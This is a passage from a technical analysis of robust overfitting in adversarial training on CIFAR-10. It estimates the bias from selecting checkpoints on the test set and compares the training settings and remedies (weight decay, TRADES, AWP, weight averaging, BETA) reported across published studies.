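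One run on one small network is still good evidence against a bias of several points, but it can't distinguish a bias of 0.1 points from one of 0.5. It also doesn't show whether the result holds for wide networks, other training methods or stronger attacks. The experiment can support little more than Rice and colleagues' conclusion that choosing the best checkpoint "does not appear to significantly overfit to the test set".

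### Calculating the size of the bias

Statistics can fill in some of what a single run leaves open. If a network has a true accuracy of $p$ under attack, its score on $n$ randomly drawn images has a standard error of

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 53%, the standard error is 0.5 points on 10,000 images and 1.6 points on 1,000. It is largest when the accuracy $p$ is 50%, because that maximizes $p(1-p)$. An ordinary classifier with 95% accuracy has a standard error of 0.2 points on 10,000 images.

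Now suppose that a run produces $k$ equally good checkpoints, and that the luck of any two of them has correlation $\rho$. The score of checkpoint $i$ is then

$$\hat{A}_i = p + s\big(\sqrt{\rho}\,C + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,E_i\big)$$

where $C$ and all the $E_i$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, roughly normally distributed. $C$ is the luck that all checkpoints share, for example because the test set happens to contain many easy photographs. It raises or lowers every score together, so it has no influence on which checkpoint wins, and it averages zero. Only the separate luck $E_i$ matters for the choice. The expected excess of the highest score is

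$$\text{bias} = s\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from the normal distribution. For 50 draws, $m_k$ is about 2.25. If the checkpoints' scores were independent, the best of 50 would be too high by 2.25 × 0.5, or about 1.1 points. With a correlation of 0.9, the bias shrinks to 0.36 points.

| Equally good checkpoints | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
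|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 points | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 1.12 points | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 1.37 points | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

The number of checkpoints affects the inflation much less than their correlation does. Going from 50 to 200 checkpoints at a correlation of 0.9 adds less than a tenth of a point.

At a correlation of 0.9, two checkpoints with 53% accuracy would differ in whether they were right on about 500 test images (5%). Independent checkpoints would differ on about half of the images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that they tend to fail on the same images. Two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Those figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.6 between networks with different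 architectures. Mania and colleagues also found high agreement among CIFAR-10 models from large automated searches.

Checkpoints from one run share an architecture, a training set and most of their training history, so they should agree more closely than 66 separate designs do. A correlation of 0.9 is therefore plausible, but it is still an assumption, and the 66 designs were ordinary classifiers tested without an attack. At a correlation of 0.6, the bias from 50 checkpoints would be 0.7 points.

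In Rice and colleagues' Wide ResNet run, the score's standard deviation over the last five epochs was 0.41 points, which gives a rough check. If all of that variation were luck with the test images, the best of 50 such checkpoints would score about 0.9 points too high. This is a loose upper limit, because some of the variation must come from real changes in the network, and five epochs are few for estimating a standard deviation.

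The estimate assumes that all checkpoints are equally good, which makes it too high for most runs. The chosen checkpoint's luck can't exceed the largest luck among all the checkpoints, and the two are guaranteed to be equal only when the checkpoints are equally good. In a run with robust overfitting, few checkpoints come close to the peak. A checkpoint that is really one point worse than another would almost never score higher on the test set, because at a correlation of 0.9 the difference in their luck has a standard deviation of only 0.22 points.

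Large swings in robust error between epochs don't imply that choosing a checkpoint on the test set inflates the score by much. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels to the training set, robust error over the last five epochs averaged 47.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The best checkpoint reached 40.2%. Chance variation on 10,000 test images is far too small to explain swings of that size, so the networks themselves must have differed from one epoch to the next, and a validation set could have found a good one.

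Mania and colleagues also describe how the possible error in test scores grows with the number of models tested. If $k$ models are fixed without reference to the $n$ test images, the errors in their scores are at most of the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, which is 2 points for 50 models and 10,000 images. If someone builds new models in response to earlier test scores, the error can reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, or 7 points for the same numbers. Choosing a checkpoint from a finished run is the first case, because training never used the test images and all the checkpoints existed before anyone compared their scores.

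### Comparison with claimed gains

A bias of about 0.4 points is small compared with an 8.2-point decline, but not compared with the improvements that new methods claim. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* introduces WOT, which recombines past weight updates during training. On ResNet-18, WOT raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.35 to 1.53 points over four existing methods. A bias of 0.36 points could account for all of the smallest gain if it affected only one side of the comparison.

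When two methods each report the best of the same number of test scores, both results are too high by similar amounts, so most of the bias cancels when the two are compared. Less of it cancels if one method's scores fluctuate more, because picking the highest of noisier scores inflates the result more. If one paper picks the checkpoint with the best test score while another selects on validation images, the difference in selection alone raises the first paper's score by a few tenths of a point relative to the second's.

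Other sources of variation can be just as large. The 1.53-point gain from WOT is measured against an early-stopped baseline of 47.43%, but the same paper also reports 48.02% for early-stopped adversarial training on ResNet-18. Against that baseline, the gain would be 0.94 points.

### Choosing with a weak attack

The calculation so far covers only the inflation from a checkpoint happening to do well on these particular test images. Using the same weak attack to choose the checkpoint and to report its score adds another error, because the highest score may belong to the checkpoint on which the attack most often misses adversarial examples that exist.

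Suppose checkpoint A scores 53% under PGD-10 and 49% under AutoAttack, while checkpoint B scores 54% and 46%. A researcher who uses PGD-10 both to choose a checkpoint and to report results will pick B and publish a robust accuracy of 54%. That is one point higher than A's score, although B is three points less accurate under AutoAttack. Choosing on a validation set doesn't help if the researcher uses PGD-10 there too, because the attack would also overestimate B's robustness on those images. Evaluating B with AutoAttack would reveal the overestimate, but the researcher would still have chosen the less robust checkpoint.

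An extreme example is label leaking, which *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes in networks trained on FGSM images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its single step, and a network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. On ImageNet, such networks classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the high score came from the attack's failure. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest FGSM score would have favoured networks with this flaw.

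In single-step training, accuracy under PGD can also suddenly fall to 0%. *Fast is better than free* (2020) recommends catching this by running PGD on a small batch of training images, which requires no test or validation images.

For ordinary adversarial training, PGD-10 appears to choose checkpoints well enough, since the ones it chose also scored 5.0 to 5.5 points higher than the final ones under AutoAttack. It was less reliable for WOT. On WRN-34-10, the checkpoint chosen by PGD-10 scored 52.23% under AutoAttack, while the final one scored 53.89%. PGD-10 may rank WOT's checkpoints differently from AutoAttack, or the held-out set may have been too small. WOT also uses held-out images to set the weights of its past updates, so its scores on those images may not be independent.

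### Tuning other settings on the test set

Selection bias arises whenever researchers use test scores to choose which network to report. Picking the training length, learning rate or weight decay with the best test score is the same error as picking the best epoch, and so is reporting only the best of several random seeds.

Training with five values of a setting and saving 50 checkpoints for each gives 250 candidates. If all of them correlate at 0.9, the expected bias is 0.45 points, little more than for a single run. But separate training runs probably correlate less than checkpoints from one run, and at a correlation of 0.6 the bias would be 0.9 points. A researcher who uses the first round of test scores to decide what to try next also comes closer to the more dangerous of the two cases Mania and colleagues describe.

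Training settings can change robust accuracy by much more than the bias from selecting on the test set. Weight decay controls how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero, and Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different value can lower robust accuracy by more than 7%. Tuning weight decay for a new method but not for its baseline can therefore create a false gain of several points, even if the researcher tunes only on validation images.

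*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) used a more cautious procedure. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, it tuned the learning rate only for the baseline, using validation images, and kept that rate for every other method, so any advantage from tuning went to the baseline.

Choosing on the test set can also strengthen a conclusion, if it favours a method that still does worse. Rice and colleagues tested whether other remedies for overfitting could replace early stopping. These included cutout, which masks a random part of each training image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images. They tried a range of settings for each and reported the best, apparently judged by test results. Even with this advantage, cutout had a robust error of 48.8% at the end of training and mixup 49.1%, compared with 46.9% for early stopping on validation images.

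Mixup reached 46.3% at its best-test checkpoint, which appears 0.6 points better than early stopping alone. But the test set was probably used to choose both the setting and the checkpoint for mixup, and neither for early stopping. That advantage could account for the 0.6-point difference.

### An audit of released code

*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) audits nine released programs that detect intrusions from records of computer activity. Four of them used test labels to select a model or a threshold. The audit shows how this selection can affect results when the test data contain few relevant cases. It does not measure how common the practice is in adversarial robustness research, but the design of its main experiment would work for CIFAR-10.

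Moon and colleagues trained 40 copies of each of four detector configurations and saved seven checkpoints per copy. They tried several ways of choosing a checkpoint for each copy, including taking the one with the best test score and taking the one from the epoch at which the other 39 copies did best on average. If an earlier epoch were generally better, as in robust overfitting, the second method would give most of the same gain as the first.

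Almost none of the gain from choosing a checkpoint on the test set remained when the epoch was chosen from other copies' results. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when real attacks rank above normal activity. For Orthrus, a detector based on a graph neural network, the average score on one dataset was 0.526 with each copy's own best checkpoint, 0.257 with the epoch chosen from the other copies' results, and 0.280 at the end of training. Across the four configurations, using the final checkpoint instead of test selection lowered the average by 0.16 to 0.33, but the order of the detectors stayed the same.

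Some of the lost gain may have been real, since each copy could have had its own best epoch. But this dataset had only 46 labelled targets, so luck could affect the score far more than it does with CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy usually peaks soon after the first learning-rate drop, so an epoch chosen from other runs should keep much of the gain.

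### The cost and use of a validation set

Choosing the checkpoint on validation images held out from the training set removes the bias but leaves fewer images for training. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* measured this effect for WOT on ResNet-18. The table adds the standard error of a robust accuracy of about 55% for each validation set size.

| Held-out images | Left for training | Standard error on held-out images | PGD-10 accuracy on test images |
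|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49,000 | 1.6 points | 55.83% |
| 2,000 | 48,000 | 1.1 points | 55.56% |
| 4,000 | 46,000 | 0.8 points | 55.10% |
| 8,000 | 42,000 | 0.6 points | 54.58% |

Robust accuracy fell by 1.25 points as the held-out set grew from 1,000 to 8,000 images, while clean accuracy stayed near 84%. The paper suggests that the smaller training set caused the drop. This result is harder to interpret because WOT uses the held-out images in training, and a larger held-out set should have helped that part of the method. The drop could be different for a method that uses held-out images only to choose a checkpoint.

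The smallest held-out set in the table has 1,000 images, so the table doesn't show how much holding out the first thousand lowers the score. If the drop is similar to that from the second thousand, it is about 0.3 points, roughly the size of the selection bias that holding out images removes. Unlike the bias, which makes the published score wrong, this drop comes from a slightly worse network.

A held-out set of 1,000 images is enough to avoid the worst of robust overfitting. If two checkpoints' per-image results have a correlation of 0.9, the sampling error in the difference between their accuracies has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. A decline of 5 points is therefore easy to detect, and choosing the wrong checkpoint makes little difference when the two are only a few tenths of a point apart. The choice of held-out images also seems to matter little. With three random held-out sets,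 WOT's accuracy under an attack using the CW loss was 52.01%, 52.36% and 52.11%.

The selected checkpoint's validation score overestimates its robustness on average, so the reported score has to come from the test set. For the best of 50 equally good checkpoints on 1,000 images, the formula gives an upward bias of 1.1 points even when the correlation between checkpoints' scores is 0.9.

The validation metric also affects which checkpoint is selected. Apicella and colleagues trained ResNet-50 without adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and the 200-class TinyImageNet. They measured how far the test accuracy of each validation-selected checkpoint fell below the best test accuracy in the same run, as a percentage of that best accuracy. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the 95th percentile of this shortfall was 1.8% when checkpoints were selected by validation accuracy and 18.3% when they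 were selected by validation cross-entropy. A few images with extremely large losses can raise the average loss while accuracy holds steady or improves, so the two metrics can reach their best values at very different epochs.

When validation accuracy also decided when to stop training, the 95th percentile rose from 1.8% to 3.0%. Apicella and colleagues did not vary the size of the validation set or use adversarial attacks. Their results still suggest finishing the planned training run and then choosing a robust network by its accuracy on attacked validation images rather than its loss.

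In some training setups, choosing the checkpoint on the test set makes little difference to the score. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added 20 million generated images to CIFAR-10, and the best network came at the end of training. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* trained against perturbations from a generative model under a cyclic learning rate, and the final checkpoint did best on validation images for every method. If robust accuracy is still rising at the end of the run, all three reporting rules should give nearly the same score.

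### Years of reuse by many researchers

Even a researcher who follows the validation rule builds on methods that survived because they did well on the same 10,000 test images. The largest direct test of this effect on CIFAR-10 is *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), which measured ordinary accuracy on a new test set.

"Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?" (Recht et al., 2018) tested 30 published models on about 2,000 new photographs. The photographs came from Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, and were matched to the original mix of search keywords. Recht et al. ran no classifier on them until the set was complete.

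Every model did worse on the new images. Common networks fell from about 93% to 85%, and the best model fell from 97.1% to 93.0%. The newest and most heavily tuned models lost the least, though they should have lost the most if years of tuning on the old test set had caused the drops. The ranking barely changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.6 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drops to small differences between the two sets of photographs. A follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), found a similar figure of 1.7 extra points on CIFAR-10.

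These results do not automatically apply to robust accuracy, because scores near 50% are noisier. Mania and colleagues calculate that 257,397 models with an accuracy of 75.6% could be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a 95% chance that every score is within one point of the model's true accuracy. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a single network with a robust accuracy of 53% has a nearly 5% chance of scoring more than a point off, so the same guarantee covers only about one network. Similar networks share much of this random error, so their ranking is more reliable than their scores.

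The closest evidence for robust models comes from Croce and colleagues, who attacked networks from RobustBench on several other image sets, including CIFAR-10.1, the public version of the new test set. Robust accuracy there correlated highly with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is good evidence that the broad ranking does not depend on the original test images. However, a high correlation would not reveal an overestimate shared by all the networks. CIFAR-10.1 also has only 2,000 images, which gives a robust accuracy a standard error of 1.1 points, too large to detect a bias of a few tenths of a point.

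## Defences retrained under the same settings

Choosing a checkpoint on the test set usually adds a few tenths of a point to a score. Ordinary training settings can change the score by several points, and papers that propose new defences rarely use the same settings. Pang and colleagues compared the settings used in 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10, then retrained networks while changing one setting at a time.

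### How much the settings differed

The 21 methods used 30 to 300 training epochs and batches of 32 to 256 images. Nine used a weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴, the value in Mądry and colleagues' code. Eight used 5×10⁻⁴ and four used 1×10⁻⁴.

Pang and colleagues record early stopping of training for only two methods, TRADES and the PGD training of Rice and colleagues. The other 19 runs end at widely different points. Qin and colleagues trained their 2019 defence for 110 epochs and first lowered the learning rate at epoch 100, so its final checkpoint comes ten epochs after the drop. Mądry and colleagues continued for 100 epochs after their first drop, and a 2018 method called curriculum adversarial training continued for 150. Robust accuracy usually peaks soon after the first drop, so a run that ends shortly afterwards gets much of the benefit of early stopping even if it isn't recorded as early stopped.

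Pang and colleagues based their experiments on the settings of Rice and colleagues: PGD training, batches of 128 images, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴. They shortened training to 110 epochs and lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105. They evaluated each network with AutoAttack and with PGD-10 using five restarts.

All the scores come from the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy, but Pang and colleagues do not say which images they used to find it. They mention that a separate validation set could trigger early stopping, and they advise others to tune settings on validation images. However, they describe their weight-decay results as the "best test accuracy", which suggests selection on the test set. If so, the bias is probably small, because only about ten epochs follow the first drop. For ten equally good checkpoints whose results have a correlation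 of 0.9, the expected bias is 0.24 points. This is negligible compared with an effect of several points, but not compared with the smallest differences they report.

### What each setting changes

These are some of their results for WRN-34-10, each with one change from the baseline:

| Change | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Weight decay 2×10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
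| Weight decay 1×10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| Adam optimizer | 81.00% | 52.54% | 46.52% |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 86.09% | 57.31% | 53.00% |
| Learning rate raised gradually over 10 epochs | 86.35% | 56.31% | 51.96% |

With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ shrinks every weight by 0.005% at each update. Cutting the weight decay to a fifth of that value lowered accuracy by 7.2 points under PGD-10 and 5.8 under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, so a researcher who tuned weight decay on clean images would have had no reason to prefer either value.

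Networks with a smaller weight decay learn faster and begin to overfit sooner, so Pang and colleagues tested whether dropping the learning rate earlier would help. They moved the drops to epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting began. Clean accuracy matched the baseline's, but robust accuracy was still lower. They had already picked the best checkpoint of every run, so early stopping doesn't remove the effect of weight decay either.

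Changing the batch size alone had a similarly large effect. Batches of 512 images lowered PGD-10 accuracy on WRN-34-10 to 50.17%, but raising the learning rate in proportion brought it back to 55.49%. Adam performed poorly at the one initial learning rate tested, 0.0001, and might do better with a better-tuned rate.

Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, gives much smaller gains. It raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.8 points here and by up to 0.7 on ResNet-18. Differences this small need repeated runs to confirm, and Pang and colleagues also warn that label smoothing can mask gradients.

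### Why PGD training seemed to catch up with TRADES

Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping lets PGD training match almost all later methods. Pang and colleagues found this puzzling because TRADES also uses early stopping, so early stopping can't explain why PGD training matched it.

They also argue that the PGD baseline of Rice and colleagues is much more robust than the original network of Mądry and colleagues even without early stopping. The original papers' figures are not directly comparable because the attacks used different numbers of steps. Rice and colleagues' final network scored 48.6% under PGD-10, while Mądry and colleagues' scored 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. AutoAttack allows a better comparison. The study that introduced WOT measured 46.78% for ordinary adversarial training at the end of a WRN-34-10 run, compared with 44.04% for the Mądry network.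 That supports the argument, although the difference is under three points and the two networks are not identical.

The training settings account for part of the puzzle. The TRADES code uses a weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴, and Rice and colleagues used 5×10⁻⁴ for PGD training. The methods also handle batch normalization differently. This operation rescales a network's internal signals by their mean and variance. While generating attacks for training, Rice and colleagues used the statistics of the current batch ("train" mode), whereas TRADES uses stored averages ("eval" mode). Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 with both methods under several combinations:

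| Weight decay | Batch normalization | PGD training: PGD-10 | TRADES: PGD-10 | PGD training: AutoAttack | TRADES: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10⁻⁴ | train | 52.08% | 54.60% | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 2×10⁻⁴ | eval | – | 54.58% | – | 51.54% |
| 5×10⁻⁴ | train | 56.60% | 57.41% | 52.19% | 53.83% |
| 5×10⁻⁴ | eval | 56.04% | 57.45% | 51.93% | 53.80% |

With matching settings, TRADES leads by 0.8 to 2.5 points under PGD-10 and by 1.6 to 2.2 under AutoAttack. But when each method uses the settings from its own code, PGD training leads by 2.0 points under PGD-10 (56.60% against 54.58%), close to the 1.8-point lead that Rice and colleagues found at the best checkpoints. They ran the public TRADES code with a different learning-rate schedule, apparently without changing its weight decay. Their result therefore probably reflects the weight decay more than the training method.

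Batch normalization mode contributed little to this difference. Across six architectures, eval mode raised clean accuracy by about 0.9 to 1.9 points but changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points.

TRADES therefore seems to improve on PGD training by roughly two points. Chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the lead, since TRADES with the larger weight decay averaged 53.94% under AutoAttack over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The PGD results, however, have no such repeats.

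Pang and colleagues state that the larger weight decay raised the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES by about 4 points. Their results show a gain of that size only on the larger model, WRN-34-20, where accuracy rose from 50.59% to 54.39%. The gain on WRN-34-10 was 2.3 points.

Even that may overstate the improvement over the published model. At the original TRADES budget of 0.031, the copy that Pang and colleagues retrained with the original weight decay and batch normalization scored 51.85%, but the network released with the TRADES paper scored 53.08%. With the larger weight decay, their average over five seeds was 54.28%, which is 2.4 points above the retrained copy but only 1.2 above the released network. The retrained copy likely scored lower partly because of the schedule, since the released code stops at epoch 76 and Pang and colleagues trained for 110 epochs. A setting that works poorly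 on one schedule may do less harm on another, so retraining every method on a common schedule can put some of them at a disadvantage.

Still, a gain of one or two points was enough to change rankings. The retrained WRN-34-20 moved to the top of the AutoAttack list for networks trained without extra data, where first and sixth place were 1.6 points apart.

### Stopping the attack early

"Early stopping" can also mean ending the attack on each training image early, which is unrelated to ending the training run early. Pang and colleagues tested friendly adversarial training, a 2020 version of this method by Zhang and colleagues. Ordinary PGD training takes all ten attack steps on every image. The friendly version stops a set number of steps after the network first misclassifies the image, and raises that number by one at two points during training. If an image is first misclassified at step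 3 and the allowance is one extra step, the network trains on the image from step 4. The training images stay close to the boundary between classes, so they are easier to learn.

| Network | Epochs at which the allowance rises | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | full attack | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| ResNet-18 | 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| ResNet-18 | 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
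| ResNet-18 | 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |
| WRN-34-10 | full attack | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-10 | 40 and 100 | 88.25% | 55.49% | 49.44% |

When the allowance rises at epochs 40 and 100, ResNet-18 appears to gain four points of clean accuracy and lose only 0.4 points under PGD-10, but it loses 2.5 points under AutoAttack. PGD-10 misses much of this loss, so using it to choose a different checkpoint would not reveal the problem. Sensible adversarial training, which also stops attacks once they succeed, had a similar but much larger weakness under RayS and AutoAttack.

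These results do not mean that the method always performs poorly. A published WRN-34-10 from Zhang and colleagues scored 53.51% under AutoAttack, higher than the PGD baseline of Pang and colleagues. Its other training settings may have compensated for the weaker attack.

### Penalties, altered images and extra data

Early stopping leaves half of a long run unused and may sacrifice some clean accuracy. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that the most robust checkpoint is often not the one with the best clean accuracy. Many researchers have looked for a method that keeps robust accuracy from falling, which would make it unnecessary to choose between the two checkpoints.

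Besides cutout, mixup and the 500,000 extra images, Rice and colleagues tried two penalties on ResNet-18. An ℓ1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training loss, and an ℓ2 penalty, which works like weight decay, adds the sum of their squares. The table gives accuracies, converted from their error rates, for the setting they judged best for each remedy. For early stopping, "final" means the checkpoint chosen using validation images.

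| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% | 81.8% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% | 84.1% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% or 48.6% | 84.3% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% | 83.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% | 76.7% |
| Extra images | 59.8% | 52.9% | 77.0% |

The paper gives two different final errors for the ℓ2 penalty. Its main table lists a final error of 55.2% and a best error of 46.4%, but repeats 55.2 where the difference should be 8.8. The fuller table in the appendix has the correct difference of 8.8 but a final error of 51.4%, which would make the difference 5.0. The text describes 55.2% as the best result from either penalty, but the ℓ1 penalty's error of 53.0% is lower, so only 51.4% fits that description. The main conclusion holds with either value, since both are well above the 46.9% error from early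 stopping.

None of the penalties or image alterations beat early stopping at the end of training, and none improved the best checkpoint's accuracy by more than 0.4 points. Only the extra images raised it substantially, by 6.5 points, though accuracy then swung widely between epochs.

### Perturbing the weights

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) extends the attack from the images to the network itself. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, observed that as the gap between robust training and test accuracy grows, small changes to the weights raise the loss more sharply. They therefore trained networks to keep the loss low even after the worst small change to the weights:

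$$\min_w \ \max_{v} \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(w+v,\; x_i+\delta_i,\; y_i) \qquad \text{with } \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|w_l\| \text{ for every layer } l$$

Each update has four steps:

1. Attack the images in the batch with PGD-10.
2. Move the weights one step in the direction that most increases the average loss on those attacked images.
3. Compute the training gradient at the shifted weights.
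4. Undo the shift and apply the training update to the original weights.

The limit is relative to the size of each layer's weights because multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 can leave the network's output unchanged. A fixed limit would allow different relative shifts in these two equivalent networks. With γ = 0.005, the shift is at most 0.5% of a layer's size. The extra work adds about 8% to training time.

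On ResNet-18, ordinary PGD training reached a best accuracy of 52.79% against a 20-step PGD attack but ended at 44.44%. With AWP, the best accuracy was 55.39% and the final accuracy was 54.73%. AWP reduced the decline from 8.4 points to 0.7 and raised the peak by 2.6 points. It clearly improved on early stopping, unlike the remedies Rice and colleagues tested using only the original images.

AWP also raised the best AutoAttack accuracy on WRN-34-10, from 52.60% to 54.04% for PGD training and from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES. Wu and colleagues define "best" as the highest accuracy at any checkpoint for each attack separately, so the scores in one row of their results may come from different checkpoints. This definition also selects for high test scores, though it does so both with and without AWP.

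Increasing γ helps only up to a point. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes most of AWP's gain to suppressing robust overfitting, and reports that large weight perturbations significantly lower the best robust accuracy. Its explanation is that resisting changes to the weights takes up capacity the network could have used to resist changes to images.

### Smoothing and averaging

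Chen and colleagues proposed two kinds of smoothing in *Robust Overfitting May Be Mitigated by Properly Learned Smoothening* (2021). To smooth the outputs, they used distillation from teacher networks, one with adversarial training and another with ordinary training. To smooth the weights, they used stochastic weight averaging, which keeps a second copy of the network, $\bar{w}$, and updates it as training proceeds:

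$$\bar{w} \leftarrow \tau\,\bar{w} + (1-\tau)\,w$$

Testing uses the averaged copy of the network. With τ = 0.999, for example, this copy mostly reflects roughly the last thousand updates, which is about two and a half epochs with batches of 128 images.

Chen and colleagues considered both the ordinary teacher and weight averaging essential. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) disputes this and finds that well-tuned distillation from the robust teacher is enough. It also cautions that the benefit of averaging may depend strongly on τ and the epoch when averaging starts. Comparison with a poorly tuned version could therefore make either technique look essential, much as a poor choice of weight decay made TRADES look weaker than PGD training.

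Averaging networks works best when they are all good but make different mistakes. During robust overfitting, the later networks get worse and bring the average down. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) therefore combined averaging with altered training images that slow the decline. In its runs, robust overfitting occurred with cutout but not with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. The averaged CutMix network kept improving throughout training and ended well above the best results from the other alterations.

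Their mixup result is more surprising. Without weight averaging, the best mixup checkpoint was significantly less robust than the best checkpoint trained with ordinary random crops, but with averaging, mixup was more robust. Rice and colleagues had found that mixup gave little benefit beyond early stopping, but they had not combined it with weight averaging.

In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), the same group reports that checkpoints from one run have equal robust accuracy overall but differ greatly on individual images. The estimate of about 0.4 points for selection bias assumed that checkpoints mostly agree. Choosing among checkpoints that often disagree would inflate the score more.

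### Giving the attacker a different objective

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) attribute robust overfitting to the loss that the training attack maximizes. Cross-entropy is a sound objective for training the network because it is an upper bound on classification error, so lowering it also limits the error. It is a poor objective for the attacker because raising an upper bound does not guarantee a misclassification.

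Suppose an attack on a ten-class network can reach either of two outputs. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 0.11 and every other class has slightly less than 0.10, so the network still classifies the image correctly. In the second, the correct class has 0.49 and a wrong class has 0.51, so the image is an adversarial example. Cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first output and 0.71 for the second, so an attacker maximizing cross-entropy chooses the first and the attack fails.

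Best Targeted Attack (BETA) maximizes the margin, a wrong class's logit minus the correct class's logit, instead of cross-entropy. It does this separately for each of the nine wrong classes and keeps the perturbation that gives the largest margin. If the largest possible margin is not positive, no adversarial example exists within the budget, although an attack may not find that maximum in practice. In BETA adversarial training (BETA-AT), the network still minimizes cross-entropy on the perturbed images, so the game is "non-zero-sum" because the attack and the network optimize different objectives.

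Robey and colleagues compared methods on ResNet-18, using held-out images to choose the best checkpoint. The number after each method is the number of attack steps during training. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images.

| Training method | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | 46.74% | 39.90% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
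| TRADES, 10 | 47.85% | 42.31% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART, 10 | 49.08% | 41.12% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA-AT, 5 | 44.02% | 43.22% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA-AT, 10 | 45.67% | 45.39% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 | 49.96% | 48.67% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

BETA-AT nearly removes the decline, but at the best checkpoint the ten-step version is 1.1 points below PGD training under PGD-10 and level with it under APGD. The 20-step version is better than PGD training under both attacks, but it needs 180 attack steps per image (20 for each wrong class), while PGD training needs ten. Some of its advantage may come from the longer attack.

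The APGD scores at the last checkpoint also look unreliable. APGD is normally stronger than PGD-10, yet it left 42.62% of images correctly classified on the final PGD-trained network, 2.7 points more than PGD-10 did. On the final MART network, it left 1.8 points more. These APGD scores are too high and therefore understate the declines for PGD training and MART. The comparison does not include the full AutoAttack.

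Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of training with the wrong attack objective. Their results show that changing the objective can nearly remove it, but AWP also cut the decline to less than a point with an attack that still maximized cross-entropy. The attack objective is therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

### Whether AutoAttack shows the same decline

Most of these studies measure the decline with PGD, which could exaggerate it. The WOT study's AutoAttack results for ordinary adversarial training allow a rough comparison with the PGD results of Wu and colleagues:

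| ResNet-18 | Best or selected | Last | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps of PGD (Wu and colleagues) | 52.79% | 44.44% | 8.4 points |
| AutoAttack (WOT study) | 48.02% | 42.48% | 5.5 points |

If the two runs were otherwise alike, AutoAttack would break about 480 more test images than PGD at the best checkpoint but only about 200 more at the last, so about a third of the decline measured with PGD would disappear under AutoAttack. This estimate is rough because the two declines come from separate studies with different selection rules. A firm answer would require running both attacks on the same pairs of checkpoints. The weight-decay results have a similar pattern, with a difference of 7.2 points under PGD-10 and 5.8 under AutoAttack. The decline of more than five points under AutoAttack still shows that robust overfitting is not just a weakness of PGD.

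### Reading best and last scores

Rice and colleagues reported the best and final result of each run side by side, and many later papers do the same. Write $B$ for a method's best score, $L$ for its last, and $G = B - L$ for the gap. The improvement of a new method over an old one at the last checkpoint is then

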